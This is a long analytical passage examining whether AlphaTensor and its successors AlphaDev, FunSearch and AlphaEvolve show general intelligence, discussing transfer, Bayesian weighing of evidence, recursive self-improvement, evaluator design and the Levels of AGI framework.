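The developers also had to deal with smaller peculiarities of tensors. For example, if u and v both change sign, the term they form with w stays the same, so the same move can be written in several ways. The developers therefore chose one way to write each move and trained the network only on that. *Some thought on AlphaTensor* finds the amount of domain knowledge in "striking contradiction" to the idea behind AlphaZero, whose name refers to starting from zero. The developers' own tests without the additions also showed that the additions were essential.

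TensorGame is also more like a board game than it looks. TechTalks points out that the two share three properties: the player can see everything, nothing happens by chance, and the moves are separate choices rather than continuous adjustments. According to the article, AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the video game StarCraft II, would have been a much worse starting point for tensors. Many problems that people solve at work lack at least one of these properties. They also usually have no exact simulator or scoring rule, so a doctor, for example, cannot try 800 continuations of a treatment before choosing the first step.

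Even if AlphaZero's method were completely general, a system trained with it need not be. The method of least squares, for example, can fit a line to data on house prices, crop yields or children's heights, but a line fitted to house prices cannot predict a child's height. AlphaTensor's trained network is like the fitted line. Its developers trained it from scratch on tensors, so it contained nothing that AlphaZero had learned about chess and could not play chess.

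A better version of the argument would consider the method together with the people who use it. If a system could read a problem in ordinary language, work out how to turn it into a game, adapt the network and run the training, it would have a real claim to generality, and AlphaZero's method might well be part of it. In AlphaTensor's case, thirteen people did everything except run the training. The LessWrong post *Article Review* predicts that the result will lead researchers to ask how to turn a task into a game, rather than how to get an AI to do it. This could be an important change for research, but researchers would still have to do the harder half of the work.

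Later events gave the argument some support. In July 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Systems of this kind combine a language model that proposes steps in a proof, a checker that rejects invalid ones, and reinforcement learning that rewards success. Reinforcement learning with an automatic checker therefore worked on problems far beyond multiplying small matrices, although this required a new kind of network and a formal language in which a program could check the proofs. Gaël Varoquaux, a machine learning researcher who described the result, thought this approach might lead to superintelligence in mathematics, but that general superintelligence was still far away.

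### How far apart the tasks were

AlphaTensor's defenders can point to one case of real transfer by the network itself, which used what it learned on other matrix sizes when it worked on 4 × 4 matrices. General intelligence presumably requires a great deal of transfer. How strongly this supports their case depends on how different the tasks are.

In this case the smaller tasks are pieces of the larger one. The board for 4 × 4 matrices starts with 64 ones. If the last row of A is zero, 48 of them remain, forming the board for 3 × 4 by 4 × 4. If the last column of A and the last row of B are also zero, 36 remain, forming the board for 3 × 3 by 3 × 4. Solutions for these two sizes helped a new program find 47-multiplication schemes quickly, much like practising chess endings, which have the same rules but fewer pieces, helps a player in full games.

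In discussions of AlphaTensor, "transfer" can also refer to things that the network did not do. Fawzi told Communications of the ACM that once the program finds a good solution in one basis, the solution "can transfer to all other instances of the problem". Anyone can do this conversion with an algebraic formula, without any learning. He also expected that what the team had built would apply to other problems, or at least provide intuition for them, and he thought that many computational problems could be expressed as tensor decompositions. In this second case, researchers transfer the ideas to new problems themselves.

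Researchers could run a more demanding test by taking the network trained on matrix multiplication, training it further on a different operation, such as multiplying polynomials, and comparing how many games it and an untrained network need to reach the best known result. If the already trained network needed far fewer games, it would have learned something about finding short decompositions in general. Researchers could then repeat the comparison on a less similar task, such as a board game or a logic puzzle, where any advantage would be surprising. Fawzi and colleagues report no such test, and a narrow AI can also transfer what it learns between tasks as similar as theirs.

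### Faster multiplication and faster AI

Training a neural network consists largely of matrix multiplication, so an AI that speeds up matrix multiplication also speeds up the development of AI. This resembles the first step of I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. *Article Review* describes an AI that finds a faster algorithm, which speeds up its own training, so it becomes smarter and makes further discoveries, and this continues until it is arbitrarily powerful. The post accepts that this could happen in principle but denies that AlphaTensor contributes to it in practice.

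The size of the gain is the first obstacle. Let f be the share of training time that goes into matrix multiplication, and s the factor by which multiplication becomes faster. Training as a whole then becomes faster by the factor

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

Suppose, for illustration, that f is 80 per cent. DeepMind's speed-ups of 10 to 20 per cent over the standard routine would then shorten a 100-day training run to between 87 and 93 days. That would be worth a lot of money to a company with large data centres. *Optimizing Matrix Multiplication*, a newsletter article about the work, makes the same point about slight accelerations in general. But the faster training would hardly make the resulting AI more intelligent. If the computing power that a given budget buys doubles every two years, waiting five months would bring the same benefit as the 20 per cent speed-up.

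The 47-multiplication scheme does not help here, because neural networks train with ordinary numbers. The developers used matrices with at least 8,192 rows to test the schemes that did make chips faster. Most of the matrices of adjustable parameters in the main part of AlphaTensor's own network are 512 by 512 or 512 by 2,048. Fast schemes save less on small matrices, so it is doubtful that AlphaTensor would have run noticeably faster with its own discoveries.

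Suppose it had, and its week of training had taken six days instead. Training had levelled off by the end of the week, according to Fawzi and colleagues, so the faster program would probably have reached much the same schemes a day earlier. An explosion requires each improvement to lead to another of at least comparable size. If the first round makes the program 15 per cent faster and each later round brings half the gain of the one before, the total gain never exceeds about 33 per cent. Schemes for matrices of a fixed size also have an absolute limit, since none can use fewer multiplications than the rank of the tensor.

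Good's argument also requires the machine to do the designing. Scientific American similarly frames the question for superintelligence as whether a system can use its skills to "reliably redesign and upgrade itself". AlphaTensor could only output schemes and could not change its own network, training or goal. According to the paper's list of contributions, Fawzi conceived the project, and colleagues adapted AlphaZero's code, designed the network, generated the training examples and built the system that timed schemes on chips. For another round of improvement, people would have had to repeat most of this work and write the new schemes into the software that trains neural networks. AlphaEvolve, a later DeepMind system, slightly sped up the training of Google's own models, but people again chose the task and used the result.

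Still, the argument is right that work on AI can speed up later work on AI. A tool can do this without being intelligent, as faster chips and better compilers have for decades. Engineers use chips to design the next chips, and nobody infers from this that a chip is a general intelligence.

### What a narrow success is evidence for

People who call AlphaTensor a sign of AGI may mean that AlphaTensor itself is general, or that the field is closer to building general systems than they had thought. These two claims need different evidence.

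We can settle whether AlphaTensor is general by looking at its inputs and outputs. Its network takes in only a table of at most 25 × 25 × 25 numbers and a few details of the game so far, and it puts out only a move and an estimate of the score. Because we can inspect the system directly, we don't have to guess what else it can do from its best result, however brilliant that result is.

Nobody can inspect the future of AI research in this way, so the claim about the field has to rest on indirect evidence. The usual way to weigh such evidence is Bayes' rule. Take a claim, and ask how probable the result would be if the claim were true and how probable it would be if the claim were false. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and

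odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

A result that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and changes nothing, however impressive it is.

Suppose, for illustration, that before October 2022 someone gave a probability of 10 per cent to the claim that the field was close to general systems. Suppose also that a result like AlphaTensor's had a probability of 30 per cent if the claim was true and 20 per cent if it was false. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so the result raises the odds from 1:9 to 1.5:9, which is a probability of about 14 per cent.

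The figure of 0.2 matters most here. It is hard to justify a very low number, because narrow systems had been beating people at difficult tasks since long before 2022, with no general system following soon after. With the prior at 10 per cent and the first probability at 0.3, the result changes as follows:

| Probability of the result if the field is not close | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the field is close, after the result |
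|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 0.1 | 3 | 25% |
| 0.03 | 10 | 53% |

Someone who believed on 5 October 2022 that only a nearly general system could beat Strassen's algorithm for 4 × 4 matrices might have chosen 0.03, and would have had good reason for alarm. A few days later, researchers showed that random walks on the flip graph could also find such schemes. The problem was therefore easier than it had looked, and a field with no general systems in sight could quite possibly have solved it. This person should have raised the 0.03 considerably and been much less alarmed.

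Selection weakens the evidence further, because DeepMind did not choose its problem at random. Fawzi and colleagues describe the search for these algorithms as "particularly amenable to automation". Suppose that a company can choose among 50 hard problems, and that its methods would solve any one of them with a probability of 10 per cent if the field is close to general systems and 5 per cent if it is not. For a problem chosen in advance, success would have a likelihood ratio of 2. But the probability of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is 99.5 per cent in the first case and 92.3 per cent in the second, a ratio of only 1.08. If the company announces only its successes, hearing of one would raise a prior of 10 per cent that the field is close to general systems to only about 11 per cent.

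Several successes can add up. Three independent results with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each would raise a probability of 10 per cent to about 27 per cent. But the results are not independent if all three come from applying the same method to problems that suit it, because the first success would lead us to expect the other two.

AlphaTensor is much better evidence for a more modest claim, that learning can guide a search through an enormous number of possibilities. This was not obvious for a game with 10^33 moves, and the experiments in which the developers removed parts of the training support it directly. The Computational Complexity post draws a similar lesson, that machine learning has "dramatically improved" such searches. It also notes that the journal had received the paper in October 2021, a year before publication, and asks what had happened since then that outsiders did not know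 about. That question mattered for judging the state of the field in late 2022, but nobody could answer it from AlphaTensor's results.

### Why people would judge a mathematician differently

Likelihood ratios also explain Chollet's point that a rare skill is evidence of wider ability in a person but not in a machine that acquired it differently than people do.

Suppose, again only for illustration, that one adult in 100 has strong and broad mathematical ability, that such a person has one chance in 10,000 of finding the 47-multiplication scheme, and that anyone else has one chance in ten million. The ratio of those chances is 1,000, so the discovery raises the probability that the person has broad ability from 1 per cent to about 91 per cent. The ratio is this high because people without broad ability almost never make such discoveries. A program built to search for schemes can find them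 without broad ability, as the random walks did, so the ratio for such a program is close to 1.

Abilities go together in people partly because they have common causes, such as schooling, health and a brain that serves all of them. To make this discovery, a person would also have had to read the literature, understand why the problem mattered, think of an approach, keep at it for months and recognise the answer. AlphaTensor's discovery required these abilities too, but DeepMind's researchers supplied them. The researchers and their program together had all the breadth we would expect of a discoverer, and it is a mistake to credit all of it to the program.

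Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the same point with intelligence tests. Language models can score above the human average on such tests, but this alone does not show that they have human-level general intelligence. Doing well on the tests may correlate with broader abilities in people, but that correlation need not hold outside our species. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", with a mix of superhuman and subhuman abilities unlike that found in people. They therefore also warn that a capable system may fail at something that looks easy to us, and that one such failure does not prove that it lacks general intelligence.

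That warning does not help the case for AlphaTensor, which was limited by its inability to attempt most tasks, not by odd mistakes. But it does matter for systems not built for the task in question. If a system trained on a wide range of material found a new scheme without a game, a special network or a set of symmetries prepared for it, its designers would have supplied much less of the breadth, and the discovery would be better evidence about the system itself.

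## AlphaDev, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, 2023 to 2025

AlphaTensor's developers built a game, a network and millions of training examples for one family of problems. Between 2023 and 2025 the same company presented AlphaDev, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, three more systems that discover algorithms. AlphaEvolve beat AlphaTensor at multiplying 4 × 4 matrices in ordinary arithmetic, and it also worked on sphere packings, data centres and chip circuits. These results look much more like general ability than anything AlphaTensor did, so it matters which parts of the systems became more general and which parts people still had to supply for each problem.

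### AlphaDev: the same method in a different game

In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) applied AlphaZero's method to sorting short lists of numbers. Programs that sort long lists break them into short pieces, so computers run the routines for three, four or five numbers extremely often. The developers made writing such a routine into a single-player game, AssemblyGame. On each move, the player adds one assembly instruction, an elementary command to the processor such as copying a number or comparing two numbers. The program is then run on test lists, and the player gains points for numbers that end up in the right place and loses points for length or running time. As in TensorGame, scoring is automatic and a trained network guides a tree search.

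AlphaDev found shorter programs than the best human ones for most of the tasks. These are the numbers of instructions:

| Task | Best human program | AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|
| Sort exactly 3 numbers | 18 | 17 |
| Sort exactly 4 numbers | 28 | 28 |
| Sort exactly 5 numbers | 46 | 42 |
| Sort up to 3 numbers | 33 | 21 |
| Sort up to 4 numbers | 66 | 37 |
| Sort up to 5 numbers | 115 | 63 |

To sort exactly three numbers, the usual program first puts two of them in order, so that B ≤ C, and later computes the smallest of A, B and C. Because B ≤ C, AlphaDev's program computes only the smaller of A and B, which saves one copying instruction. The programmer Justine (2023) published the code with comments and marked the removed line. Mankowitz and colleagues also showed by brute force that no program with fewer than 17 instructions can sort three numbers.

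A widely used version of the C++ standard library has adopted the new routines for sorting exactly three, four or five numbers. They made sorting up to 70 per cent faster for lists of five numbers, but only about 1.7 per cent faster for lists of more than 250,000.

Mankowitz and colleagues also tried a search that alters programs at random and tends to keep the improvements. Starting from nothing, it failed to find the best programs after trying up to 31 trillion candidates, while AlphaDev never needed more than 12 million. When it started from a good human program, it matched AlphaDev on lists of exactly three, four and five numbers with less computation, but it still did worse on lists of varying length, where the program has to choose between several routes. The case for crediting learning is therefore stronger here than it was after the random walks of 2022, at least for the more complicated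 programs.

A few days after the paper appeared, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, reported on Twitter that GPT-4, OpenAI's general-purpose model, had suggested removing the same copying instruction from the older program. This is a single anecdote about one trick, and anyone who asked that week already knew there was something to remove. Random search could also improve a program that was already nearly optimal. Still, nobody had trained GPT-4 to play AssemblyGame, which was the only thing AlphaDev could do.

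AssemblyGame is more general than TensorGame, because its instructions can express almost any computation, while TensorGame's moves can only express schemes. AlphaDev, the player, had not become more general in the same way. For example, to find a faster way to decode numbers in one of Google's data formats, the developers trained AlphaDev separately, with new tests. The resulting program was about three times as fast as the human-written one.

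### FunSearch: a language model writes the candidates

In December 2023 Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at the company, by then called Google DeepMind, published FunSearch in Nature. It replaced the specially trained player with a large language model, a network trained on many examples to continue text, including code. A person writes a program with one function left for the model to write, and an evaluator that runs the program and scores the result. The model receives a few of the best functions found so far and writes a new one. If the new function runs, the evaluator scores it and the system stores it for later rounds.

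FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of lists of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2, that contains no line. Three different lists form a line if the digits in every position add up to a multiple of 3. The problem is to make the cap set as large as possible. One simple cap set consists of all the lists that contain only 0s and 1s. Three such digits add up to a multiple of 3 only if they are all equal, so three different lists cannot form a line. For n = 8, this cap set contains 2^8 = 256 of the 6,561 possible lists. Mathematicians had found one with 496, and FunSearch found one with 512.

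The language model wrote a short function that gives each of the 6,561 lists a priority. A fixed program then went through the lists in that order and kept each one that did not complete a line, which produced the set of 512. The designers split the work this way because a good rule can be much shorter than the object it builds. The function is also much easier for people to interpret than AlphaTensor's coefficients.

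The part that proposes solutions was now general, as the same model could write functions for cap sets or for packing items into bins without retraining. But it is doubtful that the model's wider abilities contributed much. FunSearch needed millions of attempts per problem, and *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that it did not benefit from larger models. If a better model does not give better results, the model probably mainly supplies plausible variations, and the results depend mostly on how the evaluator selects among them.

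### AlphaEvolve's loop

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, extends the same idea to whole programs. The user describes the problem in ordinary language, supplies a program that already runs, however badly, and marks the parts that the system may change. The user also supplies an evaluator that turns any version of the program into one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

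1. It draws a program from its database, along with some earlier ones that did well.
2. It puts them into a prompt with their scores, the user's instructions and any background material, such as equations or research papers.
3. A language model replies with changes, each consisting of a piece of the old code and its replacement.
4. The system applies the changes and runs the new program through the evaluator, often on easy tests first so that bad programs fail cheaply.
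5. It adds promising programs to the database.

The database keeps different kinds of programs as well as the highest scorers, since a mediocre program may contain an idea that later leads to better results than the current best program does. This is a form of artificial evolution, and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a later and larger study of AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems, describes the evaluator as the "fitness function". Older systems of this kind changed programs at random or by handwritten rules, and most random changes break a program. A language model is trained on code people have written, so many more of its changes make sense.

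Novikov and colleagues used two models from Google's Gemini family, a fast one for many suggestions and a stronger one for occasional better ones. They list the main differences from FunSearch:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | one function of 10–20 lines | whole files, up to hundreds of lines |
| Programming language | Python | any |
| Time to score a candidate | at most 20 minutes on one processor | hours, on many chips at once |
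| Attempts needed | millions | thousands |
| Effect of a stronger language model | none | better results |

The last row is perhaps the most important for the question of generality. Novikov and colleagues tested it by running AlphaEvolve on matrix multiplication with only a small model, and the results were clearly worse. They were also worse without the background material in the prompts, and when the system always restarted from the original program instead of building on earlier ones. The model's knowledge and the evolutionary loop therefore both contributed to the results.

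### How AlphaEvolve got to 48

AlphaTensor's network chose the terms of each scheme itself. In AlphaEvolve's work on matrix multiplication, the language model instead rewrote a program that searches for terms.

That program uses numerical optimisation, which adjusts the coefficients little by little. This method has two well-known weaknesses. It can get stuck where every small adjustment makes the result worse, and it can end with coefficients like 0.4983, which give only an approximate scheme. The starting program was a standard version of the method, and the language model's changes addressed both weaknesses. The model added random noise to the coefficients, gradually reducing it, to help the search get unstuck. It also added a penalty that grows with a coefficient's distance from the nearest whole number or half. Another change, labelled "hallucination loss" in the code, replaced some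 coefficients at random during the search. Google DeepMind (2025) counts 15 rounds of changes in this example.

The evaluator ran each new version of the program on several matrix sizes from different random starting points. It rounded every coefficient to the nearest whole number or half, and scored the program by the shortest exact scheme it had found and by how often it found one. The evolved programs improved the record for 14 sizes, including these:

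| Size | Best before | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 4 by 4 × 7 | 66 | 63 |
| 4 × 4 | 49 | 48 |
| 4 × 4 by 4 × 5 | 62 | 61 |
| 4 × 5 by 5 × 6 | 93 | 90 |

For 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 matrices AlphaEvolve only matched the known 23 and 93.

AlphaEvolve's scheme multiplies 4 × 4 matrices in 48 multiplications and works for complex numbers, and therefore for real ones too. AlphaTensor had got below 49 only in characteristic 2, with 47. Applied recursively, the new scheme lowers the exponent from 2.807 to about 2.792, so two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices take about 255 million multiplications instead of 282 million. Random walks matched AlphaTensor's 47 within days but have not reproduced the 48.

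People still made some important choices. They formulated the problem as a tensor, selected the optimisation method and prompted the language model to aim for nearly whole coefficients. The published code shows that the starting program already used complex numbers, so the model did not have to introduce them. But unlike AlphaTensor, AlphaEvolve had no network designed for tensors, no prepared examples and no list of symmetries.

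### Why the older 46 does not count

Novikov and colleagues describe the 48 as the first improvement on Strassen's method for 4 × 4 matrices in 56 years. Yet Shmuel Winograd had published a method in 1968 that also takes 48 multiplications, and Abraham Waksman reduced it to 46 in 1970. Both methods assume that the order of multiplication does not matter. Winograd's starts from this identity:

a1b1 + a2b2 = (a1 + b2)(a2 + b1) − a1a2 − b1b2

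The left-hand side takes two multiplications and the right-hand side takes three. But a1a2 involves only a row of A, so the program can compute it once and use it for every column of B. Likewise, it can compute b1b2 once for each column of B and use it for every row of A. A 4 × 4 product has 16 entries, and each needs two of the mixed products, which makes 32 multiplications. The four rows and four columns need two products each, which adds 16 for a total of 48.

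Multiplying out the right-hand side gives b2a2, where the left-hand side has a2b2. These are equal for numbers but generally not for blocks, so Winograd's and Waksman's methods don't work recursively. Both methods also multiply entries of A by each other, so their products are not rank-one terms of the matrix multiplication tensor. DeepMind's claim is correct for schemes that work recursively, but a headline that omits this condition is wrong.

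### Making the 48 usable

The new scheme uses complex numbers, which makes it inefficient for matrices of real numbers. One complex multiplication takes three real ones, so k levels of recursion take about 3 × 48^k real multiplications, compared with 49^k for Strassen's scheme. The new scheme takes fewer only from k = 54, for matrices with more than 10^32 rows.

Later in 2025, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic found a scheme that uses equally few multiplications and no complex numbers. It works in any arithmetic that allows division by 2, which includes real numbers and fractions but excludes fields of characteristic 2. The Université de Lille now lists this version in its catalogue of schemes.

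Their scheme still needed 315 additions, subtractions and multiplications by constants. With a larger team, Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026), in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4×4×4×4×4⟩ algorithms into practice*, reduced these to 204. For large n the total number of operations is about λ × n^2.792, where λ = 1 + a/32 and a is the number of these cheaper operations. Going from 315 to 204 lowers λ from 10.84 to 7.38. A further trick is to convert the matrices into a more convenient form before the recursion and convert the result back afterwards. The following table compares λ with the corresponding factor for Strassen's method, as improved by Winograd and others:

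| | Strassen's method | 48 multiplications, 2025 | 48 multiplications, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without conversion | 5.73 | 10.84 | 7.38 |
| With conversion | 5.00 | 7.00 | 5.67 |

Strassen's method has the smaller factor but the larger exponent, so the newer schemes need fewer operations only above a certain matrix size. Without conversion, that size is about 4 × 10^18 rows for the 2025 scheme and about 24 million for the 2026 scheme. With conversion, the 2026 threshold falls to roughly 4,500 rows, which is within the range of matrices that people multiply. These estimates leave out the work of converting and moving data, so they are optimistic, especially the last.

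Perminov (2026), in *Fast matrix multiplication in small formats*, makes a related complaint that schemes found by AI often contain fractions, large whole numbers or complex numbers, which slow down real hardware. AlphaEvolve's evaluator counted only multiplications, and people who knew what else mattered needed more than a year to make the result useful.

### Mathematics and data centres

AlphaEvolve improved on AlphaTensor's schemes and also produced results outside matrix multiplication, which makes it more than a better specialist. Novikov and colleagues tested it on more than 50 other problems in analysis, geometry, combinatorics and number theory. It matched the best known answer in about 75 per cent of cases and improved on it in about 20 per cent, each time starting from a simple or random construction.

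One of these is the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal balls can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. The answer is 12 in three dimensions and unknown in 11, where AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 balls, one more than the previous record. It also lowered the best upper bound for a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1955, about how much two sets of numbers must overlap, from 0.380926 to 0.380924. Most of the improvements were similarly small. In many cases AlphaEvolve again developed search programs instead of answers. Each program had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve the best construction so far, so programs that made large early gains could later be replaced by programs that were good at fine adjustment.

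The engineering results show the same breadth. Google's data centres constantly have to decide which machine should run the next job, and a bad choice can leave a machine with free processors but no free memory. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for ranking the machines. If a job would take up a share c of a machine's free processing power and a share m of its free memory, the machine's score is

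−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Suppose a job would take 20 per cent of the processing power and 20 per cent of the memory on one machine, but 10 per cent of the processing power and 40 per cent of the memory on another. The first machine scores −2.4 and the second −4.75, so the job goes to the first, where it uses both resources evenly. Google tested the formula on a simulator and then adopted it in all its data centres, where it recovers 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources on average. The engineers preferred it to one based on deep reinforcement learning, the approach behind AlphaTensor, because it performed better and they could read and debug it.

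AlphaEvolve also made a matrix multiplication routine used in training Gemini 23 per cent faster on average, which shortened the whole training by 1 per cent. The routine must therefore have taken up only about 5 per cent of the training time. The gain came from a better rule for cutting large matrices into pieces that suit the chip, not from using fewer multiplications. In a third case AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in one of Google's chips, though other design software independently found the same saving.

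AlphaEvolve uses Gemini, so by speeding up Gemini's training it helped to improve itself, as in Good's argument. Novikov and colleagues call the gains so far moderate and say each cycle of improvement takes months.

Outside reactions to AlphaEvolve were warmer than those to AlphaTensor. In Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*, the physicist Mario Krenn called the AlphaEvolve paper "quite spectacular", although researchers outside the company could not yet use the system. *CodeEvolve* (2025) soon described an open-source alternative that equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine test problems. AlphaEvolve's success therefore depends less on Google's secrets than on components that others can obtain, namely a capable language model, an evaluator and a sensible way of keeping good programs.

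### A small step on the exponent in 2026

In August 2026 AlphaEvolve contributed to the other programme of research, on the exponent ω, which AlphaTensor had not addressed. Mathematicians had already reduced the search for a better upper bound on ω to an optimisation problem. Any parameters that meet certain conditions prove an upper bound, and better parameters prove a smaller one. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, rewrote the problem to handle about 7 million parameters instead of 25,000. They then designed a new program to search for good values, which lowered the bound from 2.371339 to about 2.371242. Letting AlphaEvolve modify the program, with the bound as the score, lowered it further to 2.371177.

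AlphaEvolve contributed about two fifths of the improvement. People contributed the rest and developed the theory that made the search possible. The total gain is tiny. Even if two algorithms with the old and new exponents were otherwise equally fast, the new one would save about 0.2 per cent on matrices with a million rows. Dupont and colleagues thought larger improvements would probably need new mathematical ideas.

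Their record lasted less than two months. In October, *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (Zadeh, 2026) lowered the bound to 2.37115924. Zadeh used the same theory but only 212,820 parameters, and adapted standard optimisation methods to two difficulties of the problem. As with AlphaTensor and the flip graphs, a specialist who understood the structure of the search soon did better than the more elaborate system.

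### What people still have to provide

A computer can score answers to all these problems. Counting multiplications, balls or wasted memory takes no judgement. The language model makes many mistakes, but they do little harm because the evaluator discards them. Novikov and colleagues name the need for an automated evaluator as AlphaEvolve's main limitation. In the natural sciences, for example, a computer can simulate or carry out only some of the experiments.

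Writing the evaluator can also be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and the scores that would lead it to valid solutions. In the search for matrix multiplication schemes, if the evaluator had measured only how closely the terms add up to the tensor, a program could have scored almost perfectly with coefficients that could not be rounded to an exact scheme. The developers had to know this and build the rounding into the test. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which uses AlphaEvolve to speed up calculations on encrypted data, a programmer also begins by supplying expert instructions, starting code and an evaluator.

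A score also has to show progress. An answer with 90 multiplications is better than one with 93, so evolution can build on it. A test that only accepts or rejects does not show which failed answers are closer to correct. A computer can check a complete formal proof, for example, but it may reject a nearly correct proof and nonsense alike. AlphaEvolve could not have chosen its own problems either, because nobody has an evaluator that scores which questions are worth asking.

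### Is the combination general?

The best argument for calling AlphaEvolve general is that it beat AlphaTensor at finding matrix multiplication algorithms, though it wasn't built for that task. People also had to supply much less for each problem than AlphaTensor's designers did. The same models worked on tensors, packings, data centres and circuits without retraining, and users described each problem partly in ordinary language. This breadth far exceeds AlphaTensor's transfer between matrices of different sizes.

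A defender can add that needing feedback doesn't show that a system is narrow. Engineers and chemists have general intelligence, and they still need to test their designs and run experiments, which is what an evaluator does quickly. A language model could also write many evaluators, and AlphaEvolve can already use a language model to grade qualities such as a program's simplicity.

But people can also make progress when they have no test, or when they must first work out what the test should be. Judges, teachers and managers do this every day, and mathematicians do it when they decide which definition is right. AlphaEvolve's developers say they have not optimised it for problems that only a language model can grade. The comparison with engineers therefore covers only part of an engineer's work.

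AlphaEvolve also does not learn from one problem to the next. Its database grows during a run, but the language model stays the same, so thousands of attempts at kissing numbers leave it no better at scheduling. Novikov and colleagues suggest training future models on AlphaEvolve's discoveries, which would begin to address this limitation. By Chollet's standard, which measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills, AlphaEvolve looks less impressive than its results, because it reaches high scores by trying thousands of programs. However, the language model's ability to start work on an unfamiliar problem from a short description does count in its favour.

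The breadth belongs to the language model. Gemini could write code, summarise articles and answer questions about history before anyone connected it to an evaluator, and anyone who wants to know whether it is general can test these abilities directly. The 48-multiplication scheme also shows that such a model can help to find something new when a machine checks its suggestions, which many people doubted in 2022. But the program that found the scheme was a numerical optimiser that can only search for such schemes. It is narrower than AlphaTensor, and a good human programmer might have written it.

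## Newer definitions and the dispute over whether AGI has arrived, 2023 to 2026

Chatbots built on language models came into wide use within months of AlphaTensor's publication. They could attempt almost any task described in words but did many of them badly, and a yes-or-no definition of AGI is not much help in judging such a system. Researchers therefore began to grade and score AI systems, and by 2026 some argued that language models had already reached AGI. AlphaTensor is a useful test case for the newer definitions because, unlike the early chatbots, it is extremely good at one task and cannot attempt any others.

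### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues, a group at Google DeepMind that includes Shane Legg, reviewed nine definitions of AGI and related ideas in 2023 and drew six principles from them:

- Judge what a system can do, not how it does it.
- Take both generality and performance into account.
- Require cognitive tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but not physical tasks.
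- Judge what a system could do, whether or not anyone has put it to use.
- Test it on tasks that people value in real life.
- Describe stages on a path and not just a finishing line.

The principle about valued tasks comes with a warning against measures chosen because a computer can score them. The number of multiplications in an algorithm is such a measure, although people value faster matrix multiplication.

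Generality and performance become the columns and rows of a table. Here it is in shortened form, with the examples that Morris and colleagues chose in September 2023:

| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | | calculators | crowdsourced human work |
| 1, Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
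| 2, Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | none yet |
| 3, Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | none yet |
| 4, Exceptional | 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5, Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | none yet (superintelligence) |

The percentiles refer only to people who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. A system is rated at a level if it reaches that level on most of the tasks in its range. In 2023, for example, ChatGPT wrote short essays at the Competent level but was Emerging at mathematics and most other tasks, so it counted as an Emerging AGI. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, does its single task better than the world's top scientists, so it counts as Superhuman Narrow AI.

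This scheme uses rows for performance and columns for generality, so a narrow system that improves moves down the narrow column but does not become general. Superintelligence is the last cell of the general column and requires superhuman performance across a wide range of tasks. Beating every human at something would not by itself make AlphaTensor a superintelligence, because that shows its level of performance and not its generality.

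Morris and colleagues do not list AlphaTensor, but it clearly belongs in the narrow column of their table. They write that a system is shown not to be an AGI at a given level if it cannot do tasks that people typically can. AlphaTensor cannot read a sentence or do almost anything else that people typically can. It also lacks the metacognitive abilities that the general column requires. It could not recognise that it needed help, and its developers had to rebuild parts of it before it could learn a different operation.

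### Did AlphaTensor outperform all humans?

The row is harder to determine. AlphaTensor descends from AlphaZero, which is in the highest row, but it only equalled the best known result at most of the sizes it tried. It tried 20 sizes in two kinds of arithmetic, or 40 problems, and set a new record on eight. If "superhuman" means beating everyone on most tasks in the range, AlphaTensor did not qualify even in October 2022. That reading is a little harsh, since seven multiplications is the minimum for 2 × 2 matrices and AlphaTensor could only tie there. It may be fairer to apply the label only to the problems where AlphaTensor set a record.

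Percentiles also work badly for a skill that hardly anyone has. Suppose 50 people in the world are competent at searching for schemes. A system that beats 49 of them is only at the 98th percentile. It has to beat all 50 to pass the 99th, which makes the Exceptional and Superhuman levels the same.

Kauers and Moosbauer beat AlphaTensor's 96-multiplication scheme for 5 × 5 matrices within days, with a scheme that used 95. If that counts as a human result, AlphaTensor did not outperform 100 per cent of humans for long. A defender would object that they used a computer. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the humans in such a comparison may use tools, and suggest that this should depend on how people really do the task. For example, they would judge a self-driving car's safety against that of a driver who has modern safety equipment. By the same reasoning, AlphaTensor's competitors should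 have computers, since researchers in this field had been using them for decades.

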